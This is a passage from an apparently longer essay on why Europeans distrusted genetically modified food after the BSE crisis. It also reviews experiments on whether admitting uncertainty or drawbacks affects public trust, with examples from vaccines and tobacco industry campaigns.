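Shoppers can reject a food by not buying it, while people who live near a planned waste site can only fight it or put up with it. In the late 1990s European supermarkets feared that shoppers would reject genetically modified (GM) food, and most stopped putting it in their own products. Scientists alter the genes of GM crops in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species so that the plant can survive a weedkiller or poison the insects that eat it.

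The companies that sold GM crops said the food was safe to eat, and they have turned out to be largely right. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM food was riskier to eat than other food. It also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM ingredients since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little, and found no difference that suggested GM food was causing disease. Much of the public still disagrees. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% thought GM food was unsafe to eat and 13% thought it was safe.

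The companies had weaker answers to other questions, such as how the crops would affect wildlife, who would profit from them, and why nobody had asked the public first.

### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986, after it had spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. In 1989 government advisers led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. For the next seven years ministers repeated the reassurance but left out the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras.

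On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that doctors had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that infected beef was the most likely source. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers had sincerely thought the risk was remote, and were so worried about alarming the public that they ran what the inquiry called a "campaign of reassurance". People felt betrayed when the government changed its position.

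Unlike the tobacco companies, which had contradicted their own scientists, British ministers passed on their scientists' best guess but left out the warning that came with it. Six months after Dorrell's announcement, the first shipments of GM soya left for Europe.

### Unlabelled soya

By 1996 two British supermarket chains were selling paste made from GM tomatoes, labelled as a GM product and priced lower than ordinary paste. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament's science office, found that consumers had received it relatively well.

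Monsanto, an American chemical company that was becoming a biotechnology company, had engineered soybeans to survive Roundup, its best-selling weedkiller. American farmers and merchants mixed the new beans with ordinary ones because separating them would have been difficult and would have raised costs, according to The Independent's *It's hard to swallow*. Monsanto also maintained that consumers didn't need to know which beans they were eating because there was no difference between them, according to *Un caso di greenwashing ormai classico*, Bruno's (2022) critical essay on the company's publicity. Soya is in so many processed foods that most Europeans could not have avoided the new beans even if they had known about them. British supermarkets eventually agreed to label foods that "might contain" GM ingredients, and the labels appeared in 1998.

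Monsanto had once planned to move more slowly. Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), reporting for the New York Times, obtained a draft strategy from October 1986 in which executives proposed recruiting environmental and consumer groups as regular advisers. Late that year four executives visited Vice President George Bush to ask for federal regulation, which they expected to calm a nervous public. Earle Harbison, then the company's president, thought that winning support would take at least a decade. In the early 1990s a new management team under Robert Shapiro dropped the plan, confident that science had resolved the worries.

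In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced a policy under which companies could sell GM foods without government approval and would decide what to test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ruled out compulsory labels because they might suggest a reason for concern. Some of its own scientists objected to the policy. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, wrote that the industry had no data to support its claim that genetic engineering had no worrying unintended effects, and three toxicologists wanted limited testing. Later research has not confirmed their fears about the crops on sale, but in 1992 the industry was more certain than its evidence justified.

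Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had opposed biotechnology for more than a decade, told Eichenwald and colleagues that compulsory tests and labels would have made it harder for him to mobilise opposition. Thomas Urban, the retired head of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, thought Monsanto should have insisted on labels. Both men were speaking with hindsight, and Rifkin would probably have campaigned against the crops anyway.

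Shoppers also got no benefit from the new soya, which made weed control easier for farmers. The economist Michael Lipton, who supported the technology, thought the trouble would never have started if Monsanto had spent its money on an egg without cholesterol. He told Specter (2000), in *The Pharmageddon Riddle*, that electricity is a fantastic invention, but that few consumers would have seen its value if the first two products had been the electric chair and the cattle prod.

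### Monsanto's £1 million campaign

In the summer of 1998 Monsanto spent £1 million on advertisements in the British press. One, quoted in *Selling a Revolution*, a campaigner's talk on the company's publicity (Holder, 1999), began "Food biotechnology is a matter of opinions" and said Monsanto thought readers should hear them all. The advertisements gave contact details for Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. Others argued that GM crops needed less pesticide and would help feed the hungry. According to edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops*, the company was aiming at the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society.

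Monsanto had also hired the pollster Stan Greenberg, who had worked for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, to track British opinion. In November 1998 his findings reached the press through Greenpeace:

| Share of the British public | October 1997 | May 1998 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found GM food unacceptable | 38% | not reported | 51% |
| Felt extremely negative about GM food | 20% | not reported | about 33% |
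| Felt negative about the term "genetic modification" | 36% | 44% | 50% |

News reports differ on the first figure in the table. FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998), from the website of Farmers Weekly, gave the 1997 share as 35%, drawing on The Independent, and FWi's *Document leak hits Monsanto* (1998) repeated it nine days later. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported 38%. The 38% figure is safer because BioWorld also gave the month of each survey, and it makes the rise about 13 points in eleven months.

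Greenberg wrote that each time he thought public opinion had reached its low point, it fell further. The campaign failed to stop the decline, but there is no good evidence that the advertisements sped it up. The third row of the table shows that negative feeling about "genetic modification" had already risen eight points by May, before the campaign, and rose another six by September. The later rise was slightly faster per month, but polls of this kind have margins of error of a few points, so the difference may be chance.

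Greenberg blamed much of the slide on mad cow disease. More than a year after the beef crisis, he wrote, the public had not "recovered its faith in the system for ensuring safe foods". He also reported that focus groups became less supportive of the seed when told that British food safety agencies had approved it. The approval may have reminded people of the beef crisis, or made them wonder why the seed had needed approval at all.

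The campaign may have done better with its intended readers. Greenberg found growing support among civil servants, members of Parliament and the "socio-economic elite", and half the MPs he surveyed thought the benefits of GM food outweighed the risks. But supermarkets decided what went on sale, and their managers were angry. One told Greenberg's researchers that "we have not been given a choice" about stocking GM products. The managers thought Monsanto had left them the job of winning over the public, and by the autumn they were open to a moratorium that would relieve them of the problem.

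Swiss companies handled a similar dispute better that June, when voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering by two to one. Holder attributes the result to a coalition of scientists, patients' groups and farmers' unions that argued the case in public while the companies stayed in the background. However, the limits would also have affected medical research, and voters may have rejected them to protect new medicines. Gaskell reports in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* that Europeans surveyed opposed GM food but were very positive about using the same science to make medicines.

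### What else moved opinion

Others also gave the British reasons to worry in 1998. In March the US Department of Agriculture and a cottonseed company patented a way to make plants produce sterile seeds. Activists named it the Terminator and warned that it would stop poor farmers from saving seed. Monsanto offered $1.9 billion for the cottonseed company in May. In April the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its products. In June, as Monsanto's advertisements were appearing, the Prince of Wales, who believed that genetic modification belonged to God alone, called for a public debate. The columnist George Monbiot, a critic of the industry, wrote that Monsanto had suddenly got the debate it claimed to want and "doesn't seem to like it at all" (Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*).

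Opposition was already growing by then. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes Towards Genetic Engineering* reproduces a MORI poll from 6–8 June in which 61% of people disagreed that they would be happy to eat GM food, up from 53% in 1996. Tasker (1998), in *MORI poll shows growing number are against GM crops*, notes that the pressure group GeneWatch paid for the poll. But GeneWatch had little control over the trend, because the earlier poll had asked the same question.

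In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not yet published the work, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the Guardian printed a letter from about 20 scientists supporting him, and GM food led the national news for more than a week. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed his data that June and judged the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion.

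Ministers blamed the press, and Jack Cunningham, the cabinet minister in charge of GM policy, accused it of "mass hysteria" and said people should not compare GM food with BSE. He was right that much of the coverage was poor. The Express ran the headline "Mutant crops could kill you", and the Guardian wrongly reported that Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, controlled the patent on a gene that Pusztai had used. Durant and Lindsey found that coverage differed most between newspapers that campaigned against GM food and those that did not, and the campaigners included both tabloids and broadsheets.

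Cunningham's complaint doesn't explain public opinion, though, because Greenberg had found a majority against GM food five months before the uproar of February 1999. Newspaper articles about GM food were also more likely to mention BSE before the story broke than at its height. A quarter did so in January, compared with 13% over the first half of the year. Reporters treated the subject as politics, with political journalists writing about a third of the news stories and science journalists about a tenth. At the time, most people told MORI that they did not trust ministers to make the right decisions on food safety.

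In May 1999 the government gave people another reason for suspicion when a leaked strategy document showed that it was trying to enlist "eminent scientists" to carry its public relations messages. Cunningham had just told the Independent on Sunday that no such exercise existed, according to The Independent's *Exposed*.

### A ruling and an apology

The Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates advertisements in the British press, received 81 complaints about Monsanto's campaign. In February 1999 The Observer obtained the regulator's draft ruling, which called some of the campaign's claims "wrong, unproven, misleading and confusing" and faulted the company for stating its opinions as accepted fact (reprinted in GMWatch's *Monsanto's shameful record of false advertising*).

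The final ruling, in August, was milder. The regulator upheld four objections and dismissed most of the others, including those to Monsanto's claims about environmental benefits. Two of the four concerned advertisements that could have led readers to think 20 countries, including Britain, had approved the company's GM tomatoes and potatoes. In the third, Monsanto had quoted academics who described genetic engineering as an extension of traditional plant breeding, without mentioning that experts were divided on the point. The fourth concerned its claim of 20 years of rigorous safety testing. The Independent's *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim* reported that before 1983 the company's scientists had been developing the technique and had not studied its effects on people or the environment. Sixteen years of testing was still a lot, but the exaggeration gave critics a proven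 falsehood to quote about a product that was probably safe.

Monsanto (1999) apologised the same month, saying it had not allowed enough for cultural differences between Britain and the United States. Its president, Hendrik Verfaillie, had admitted in March that the European campaign had backfired and that activists had outsmarted the company, according to FWi's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999). In October Shapiro told a Greenpeace conference by video link that people had understandably taken the company's confidence for arrogance, and that "too often we forgot to listen". The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes* also reported his view that Monsanto had antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

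Critics gave him little credit for the apology. *Bob's Box of Tricks* (Kingsnorth, 1999) called his contrite tone the company's newest public relations ploy. By then, seven supermarket chains in five European countries had agreed to work together to find GM-free supplies, so Monsanto apologised after it had lost its customers.

### What people said in 55 focus groups

If the food was safe, why did people object to it? Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, a study that researchers know by its project name, PABE, tried to find out by listening to them. The team ran 55 focus groups between 1998 and 2000, eleven each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Its leader was Brian Wynne, who had interviewed the Cumbrian sheep farmers. The researchers also interviewed officials, company staff and campaigners about what they thought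 the public believed, and compared the two. They identified ten common beliefs about the public that the focus groups contradicted or complicated, and called them myths:

| What officials, companies and campaigners tended to believe | What the focus groups suggested |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of the science is the root of the problem | People knew little about the techniques, but few of their concerns rested on false beliefs |
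| People are either for or against GM crops | Most had mixed feelings |
| People accept GM medicine and refuse GM food | They preferred medical uses partly because they thought testing and regulation were better there |
| Europeans are selfish towards poor countries | They liked the aim of feeding the hungry and doubted that companies would pursue it |
| People want labels so that they can choose | They also wanted to send companies a message, trace any harm, and see that nobody had anything to hide |
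| People wrongly think GM crops are unnatural | They called them unnatural, but did not think other modern farming was natural |
| BSE destroyed trust in regulators | They saw BSE as typical of how regulators behave |
| People demand zero risk | They took uncertainty for granted and objected when officials denied it |
| The real objections are ethical or political | Their worries about risk and about ethics were hard to separate |
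| Sensational media manipulate people | They compared news reports with what they already knew |

Participants knew that bees fly from field to field and that some people don't follow rules, but they drew most on the past conduct of the organisations that develop and regulate new technologies. They brought up BSE and many other cases, and thought policymakers had learned nothing from them. They asked who had decided that GM crops should be developed, why nobody had told them before the food arrived, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Monsanto's advertisements about pesticides and world hunger addressed none of these questions. Participants saw the industry's promise to feed the world as a marketing ploy, because they saw no evidence that companies were trying to keep it.

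Focus groups can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would have missed. They can't measure how common each reason is, because the researchers choose the participants and a few talkative people can steer a group. People may also give the reasons that sound best in front of others. Wynne had been criticising the deficit model for a decade, so he was probably inclined to notice evidence against it, but the team included researchers from all five countries, and they found much the same arguments everywhere.

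Many Europeans were mistaken about genes, but there's little sign that correcting them would have made them like the food. In polls of the time, only about a third of people knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. When researchers compared surveys from 1991, 1993 and 1996, however, they found that knowledge of biotechnology had risen along with scepticism, according to Greenpeace's *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say "No!" to Genetically Engineered Products*, which cites an article in Nature.

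### Whether trust is a cause or a consequence

Marris and colleagues thought that distrust of institutions had shaped people's views of GM food. People who dislike GM food may also come to distrust anyone who promotes it. The Yucca Mountain surveys could not distinguish between these two explanations, and researchers on GM food tried harder to do so.

In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) ran an experiment with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. They first measured participants' attitudes to genetic modification in food. They then gave participants information about either a particular GM beer or yoghurt or the technology in general, and attributed it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government body. Afterwards they asked participants about risks and benefits and how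 much they trusted the source.

The information had little effect on people's attitudes, and its type and named source made little difference. How much people trusted the source depended on the attitudes they already held.

An earlier paper from the same research programme, *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods* by Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues, found that information made people less likely to choose the GM version of a product. The researchers thought the information had reminded people of opinions they already held. Danes, Italians and Britons also thought industry was less honest than the other sources, but Germans did not. The researchers warned that their results probably apply only where people have already made up their minds about GM food.

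This experiment is good evidence that a better messenger cannot do much once people have a settled view, because the researchers chose which source each message would carry. It is weaker evidence that attitudes cause trust, because they could not assign people's attitudes. They measured attitudes before trust, which is better than asking about both at once, but an earlier experience, such as the beef crisis, could have produced both.

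In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Poortinga and Pidgeon used three sets of British survey data to compare two explanations of the link between trust in regulators and acceptance of GM food. In the first, trust affects how risky or useful people think GM food is, and those judgments decide whether they accept it. In the second, people have a generally good or bad feeling about GM food, which influences everything else they say about it, including whether they trust its regulators.

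The two explanations predict different patterns. If the first is right, people who see the same risks and benefits should be about equally willing to accept GM food, whether or not they trust regulators. If the second is right, trust should have little connection with perceived risk among people who are equally willing to accept the food. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that the second explanation fitted better, and concluded that trust reflected whether people accepted GM food.

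Their analysis can show which explanation the answers fit, but not where the general feeling came from, because each survey records a single moment. PABE's participants said it came from years of watching governments and companies. All three studies could therefore be right. People might learn from BSE and similar cases how institutions behave, form a view of GM food partly on that basis, and then judge each new messenger by that view. On this account, Monsanto's attempt to sound open in 1998 came too late to change many minds, and labelling the soya in 1996 would have had more effect.

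A proper test of this would have followed the same people from before March 1996 until after the soya arrived, both in Britain and in a country with no beef crisis, but nobody ran one. The closest comparison is PABE's finding that people in all five countries used much the same arguments, although the crisis began in Britain and hit it hardest. So BSE alone can't explain European attitudes, which fits with participants calling it one example among many.

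### Moratorium and labels in Europe

In June 1999 a majority of the European Union's environment ministers agreed to stop approving new GM crops. This "de facto" moratorium, which was never passed into law, lasted until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

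Since 2004 EU law has required a label on any food with more than 0.9% of a GM ingredient, even a refined oil in which no test could detect the altered gene. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label. Supermarkets stock very little food labelled as GM, yet European farmers import millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for their animals. Since 2015 member states have also been able to ban farmers from growing an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

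Britain paused commercial planting in 1999 to test how the crops affected wildlife. In trials on more than 200 fields, researchers found fewer weeds and weed seeds, which insects and birds eat, among GM beet and oilseed rape than among the ordinary crops, but more among GM maize. The weedkiller that farmers could spray on the GM crops caused these differences. The evidence therefore supported concern about wildlife, which English Nature, the government's conservation agency, had raised in 1998, more than concern about eating the food.

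The government also held a public debate in 2003 called "GM Nation?", which GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict* (2003) describes as a resounding rejection. But people who go to meetings about GM crops tend to have strong opinions. Ipsos' *GM Food* summarises a survey for the University of East Anglia, taken just after the debate, in which 36% of the public opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were neither for nor against. Some 85% thought scientists did not know enough about the long-term health effects of GM food, and 56% thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Most of the public seemed ambivalent, like PABE's focus groups.

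Rejecting GM food could do more harm where food was scarce than it did in well-fed Europe. In 2002, with nearly three million Zambians short of food, their government refused American maize because some of it was GM. The government cited doubts about safety, and officials also worried about losing exports to Europe. Other donors sent food instead, but the refusal delayed help to hungry people over a risk for which there was no good evidence.

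### Labels in the United States

American companies kept resisting labels. In 2012 they spent about $45 million opposing a Californian labelling proposal, which voters narrowly rejected. Vermont's 2014 labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016, but later that month Congress replaced it with a national standard, which became compulsory in 2022. Companies must disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, but the Department of Agriculture let them do so with a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and exempted highly refined ingredients such as most sugar and oil. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had been wrong to exempt the refined ingredients.

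Since 1992 the companies had argued that a label would frighten people for no reason. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) tested this in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* by comparing surveys of Vermonters with surveys of other Americans, before and after labels appeared in Vermont. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by about 19% relative to the rest of the country. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggested that labels give people a sense of control, which would fit the earlier finding that people worry less about hazards they can choose to avoid.

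The result comes from one small state, Vermont, where people were unusually hostile to begin with and the political fight had just ended, so some opposition might have faded without any labels. Large companies also put the labels on packs nationwide to avoid making separate ones for Vermont, so the comparison group saw some too, which would make the measured effect too small. People's survey answers may also differ from what they buy. *GMO and Non-GMO Labeling Effects* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2023) examined supermarket sales and found that publicity about the proposed laws had moved shoppers towards products labelled as non-GM, while the compulsory labels themselves had no further effect. Neither study supports the companies' fear of labels. If anything, years of public argument over labels seem to have harmed the companies more than the labels did.

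### New genomic techniques

Since the 2010s plant breeders have been able to edit a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. The EU calls these methods new genomic techniques, and its highest court ruled in 2018 that plants bred with them fall under the existing GM rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants from most of those rules if they have only a limited number of changes that could also have come about through ordinary breeding. Plants with more complex changes, and any that tolerate weedkillers, would stay under the GM rules. The agreement still needed formal approval, and the new rules would apply only two years after becoming law.

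Scientists have a good case that many of these plants are no riskier than ordinary ones. But the agreement requires a label only on the seed sold to farmers, so shoppers won't know whether they are eating these plants. England went further in November 2025, when it began allowing such plants onto the market with no label on the food.

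## Experiments on admitting risk and on honest messages from distrusted sources, 2002 to today

The companies that fought GM labels expected shoppers to treat any disclosure as a warning. Similarly, officials often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit a risk or a doubt. Researchers have tested this fear by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same message, so that any difference in the groups' responses too large to be chance comes from the message. The surveys about the Nevada advertisements had no such comparison.

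### Admitting that a number is uncertain

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues reported five experiments on whether readers mind being told that a figure might be wrong. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text cited an official report that put the number of people out of work at 1,484,000. One group read only that, another also read a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

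Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the number and the report's writers. Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. The differences between the range and no caveat were small enough to be due to chance, but the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point.

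In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others a vague sentence like the one about unemployment.

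The table gives the effect of each caveat in standard deviations so that readers can compare different studies. A fall of 0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw no caveat trusted the number more than a typical reader of the vague sentence did. A fall of 0.15 corresponds to 56%, and no effect would correspond to 50%.

| Experiments | Caveat | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
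| van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments combined | Range | −0.15 | about 0 |
| | Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | about −0.04 |
| | Vague sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |

Readers can see from a range how wrong a number could be, but they have to guess if they are told only that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". Single words such as "estimated" did no harm, apparently because readers did not notice that they expressed doubt, so an organisation that relies on such words has disclosed very little.

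Van der Bles and colleagues also tested the range outside the laboratory. On 15 October 2019 the BBC News website showed readers different versions of a real article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline figure of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness above 5 out of 7. In another experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted the official immigration figure less to begin with, but a caveat affected them no differently from anyone else.

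Other results are less reassuring. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, concluded that people's reactions depend on whether the evidence fits what they already believe. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

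Kerr and colleagues did not find in any of their own experiments that admitting uncertainty made people trust a number or its source more. Giving an honest range therefore barely changes people's trust at the moment they read it.

### When a confident statement turns out to be wrong

British ministers' confidence about beef hurt them only when the news changed in March 1996. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that recreated that situation on a small scale in November 2020, before most people knew how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. The researchers asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise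 estimate. Both groups then learned that, a week later, the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. The bad news lowered trust in both, but more among those who had heard the confident version, who ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the others. Their willingness to take the vaccine also fell further. Other researchers have found a similar protective effect when a vaccine did worse than expected but stayed within the range that officials had announced.

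The announcements differed in more than the range, since the confident representative also promised that the government would be able to lift restrictions, while the cautious one said it might. Participants may have been punishing the broken promise as much as the false precision. They were also only imagining the events, and the "week" passed in minutes. Still, the experiment shows why candour can look pointless on the day of an announcement but be valuable later.

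### Admitting drawbacks

Admitting a drawback is harder than admitting a margin of error, because it gives people a reason to refuse the product. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, comparing vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described either its good features or its bad ones. People who read about the bad features were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it left people with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

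In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argued that officials can discuss a known drawback with people who hesitate because of it. People who hesitate because they suspect a cover-up are harder to reach. A health authority that will need the public's cooperation in the next epidemic could reasonably accept fewer vaccinations now in return for more trust later.

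*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports experiments in which British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that set out risks, benefits and doubts. Participants trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power significantly more strongly, so promoters of a technology may still prefer persuasion. With COVID-19 vaccines, participants trusted the two messages about equally and were as willing to be vaccinated after either.

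On this evidence, a nuclear company that wanted support this year would choose the persuasive version. Persuasive advertisements won over almost nobody in Nevada, but Nevadans were reacting to an industry and a government department they already knew, whereas the British participants had only a text in front of them. The balanced messages also did best with people who started out neutral or hostile, whom the planners of the Nevada Initiative most wanted to reach.

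Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Denmark, which stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 after reports of rare and sometimes fatal blood clots. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* compared surveys from shortly before and after the reports and found that willingness to be vaccinated held up. Danes have unusually high trust in their government, and they could take other vaccines, so publicly admitting the danger may have done less harm there than it would elsewhere.

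In November 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a statement on its website that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that a link could not be ruled out, although decades of research have found no link. For *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. According to the Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine's *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*, people who read the new text thought side effects more likely, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the agency less. They also agreed more with reasoning common in science denial, such as demanding impossible standards of proof.

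The vaccine studies by Petersen's and Böhm's groups are compatible because Petersen's participants learned about real drawbacks, while the CDC's new text in Böhm's study implied a danger for which there was no good evidence. In the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), Böhm's group said that its result was not an argument against openness and that officials should express doubt in proportion to the evidence. For decades, tobacco companies did the opposite by presenting a settled question as open, though their exaggerated doubt made a product seem safer.

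### "Think. Don't Smoke"

People may reject even a true statement from an organisation they already distrust. In the late 1990s Philip Morris began a television campaign that told teenagers "Think. Don't Smoke." In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative, launched a rival campaign called "truth", much of it about the conduct of tobacco companies.

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's anti-smoking advertisements in *Getting to the truth* (2002). They surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone before the "truth" campaign and ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen the "truth" advertisements held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, and those who had seen the Philip Morris ones generally did not. Myers (2002), in a campaign group's statement that September titled *Philip Morris' Termination of Ineffective 'Anti-Smoking' Ads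 Is Positive Step*, adds that the Philip Morris advertisements may have made teenagers more open to smoking. Philip Morris had reportedly taken them off the air by then.

The foundation was evaluating its own campaign against a competitor's. Teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes may also have paid more attention to Philip Morris's advertisements, which would make the advertisements look harmful even if they had no effect. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues partly dealt with this bias by following the same young people over time in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (2009). Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" became more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, but were no more likely to start.

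For *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising* (2006), Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues used television ratings, rather than memory, to estimate how often the average teenager in each of 75 American media markets would have seen the companies' advertisements. They matched these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002, and allowed for tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertising in each place.

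The companies' advertisements aimed at teenagers had almost no relation to what teenagers believed or did. Among students in grades 10 and 12, aged roughly 15 to 18, each additional viewing of an advertisement urging parents to talk to their children was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. If 25% of these students smoked, 12% higher odds would bring the share to about 27%. The companies might have bought more airtime where teenage smoking was already more common, and statistical controls can only partly rule this out.

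The two campaigns differed in content as well as sponsor, so these results don't show that teenagers dismissed a true message because of who sent it. The Philip Morris advertisements left out the most important fact, that smoking causes disease. In HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*, Wakefield's group pointed to testimony by Carolyn Levy, who directed the company's youth programmes, that they aimed to delay smoking until 18. Public health campaigns aim to stop people from ever starting. Internal documents indicate that the company tracked press coverage and its own image but never tested whether the advertisements reduced smoking.

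In a 2025 study of anti-smoking advertisements in China, *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, adolescents also ranked the Philip Morris advertisement among the least effective. They thought its romance and humour did not work.

### Who pays for the science

A better test would keep the message the same and change its source. Tess Legg of the University of Bath and colleagues came closer to this in *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, published in 2024. They used the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International set up in 2017 with a pledge of $1 billion over 12 years. The foundation described itself as independent and said its research would help end smoking.

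The researchers recruited 1,580 British adults in October 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,337 who had an opinion on every question. Each person read a description of one organisation, taken from its own website, and rated its science from 1 to 7. People who read about the foundation learned who funded it only after rating it, and then answered the same questions again.

| Organisation | Average trust (1–7) |
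|---|---|
| Cancer Research UK, a charity independent of the industry | 5.79 |
| The foundation, before people knew about its funding | 5.04 |
| The foundation, after people knew | 4.77 |
| Philip Morris International | 4.66 |

The company therefore gained about 0.4 of a point by putting its money through a foundation, and the disclosure removed about 70% of that gain. After learning who paid, people thought the foundation's scientists were just as competent but doubted their honesty and findings more. This matches the distinction between trust in competence and trust in motives.

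These figures are probably rough, because people who answer the same question twice, with a damning fact in between, can guess which answer the researchers expect. The researchers also belong to a group that monitors the tobacco industry, and the University of Bath announced the result as evidence that Philip Morris was successfully building trust. The score of 4.66 is surprising because it is above the middle of the scale. Distrust of Philip Morris in Britain does not lead people to reject its science outright, at least when they have just read the company's description of itself. People with conservative views trusted the company more and changed their minds less when they learned about the foundation's funding.

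Only a third party can correct this sort of concealment, because the organisation that benefits from it has no reason to. After an American court ruled in 2006 that tobacco companies had committed fraud, it made them publish corrective statements. Researchers who tested drafts generally found that reading them corrected some mistaken beliefs about smoking. In a 2018 national survey, about 40% of American adults said they had seen the finished advertisements.

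It is hard to tell from this whether people believed the companies. The statements begin by saying that a federal court ordered them, so readers may have been trusting the court. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same facts with and without the line about the court, and with different companies' names attached.

### Vaping and the cost of distrust

E-cigarettes carry risks, but they deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, and scientists broadly agree that they are much less harmful than cigarettes. Smokers in England have become less likely to believe this. In the Smoking Toolkit Study, a long-running survey, the share of smokers who thought e-cigarettes less harmful than cigarettes fell from 44% in 2014 to 27% in 2023, and the share who thought them more harmful rose from 11% to 23%.

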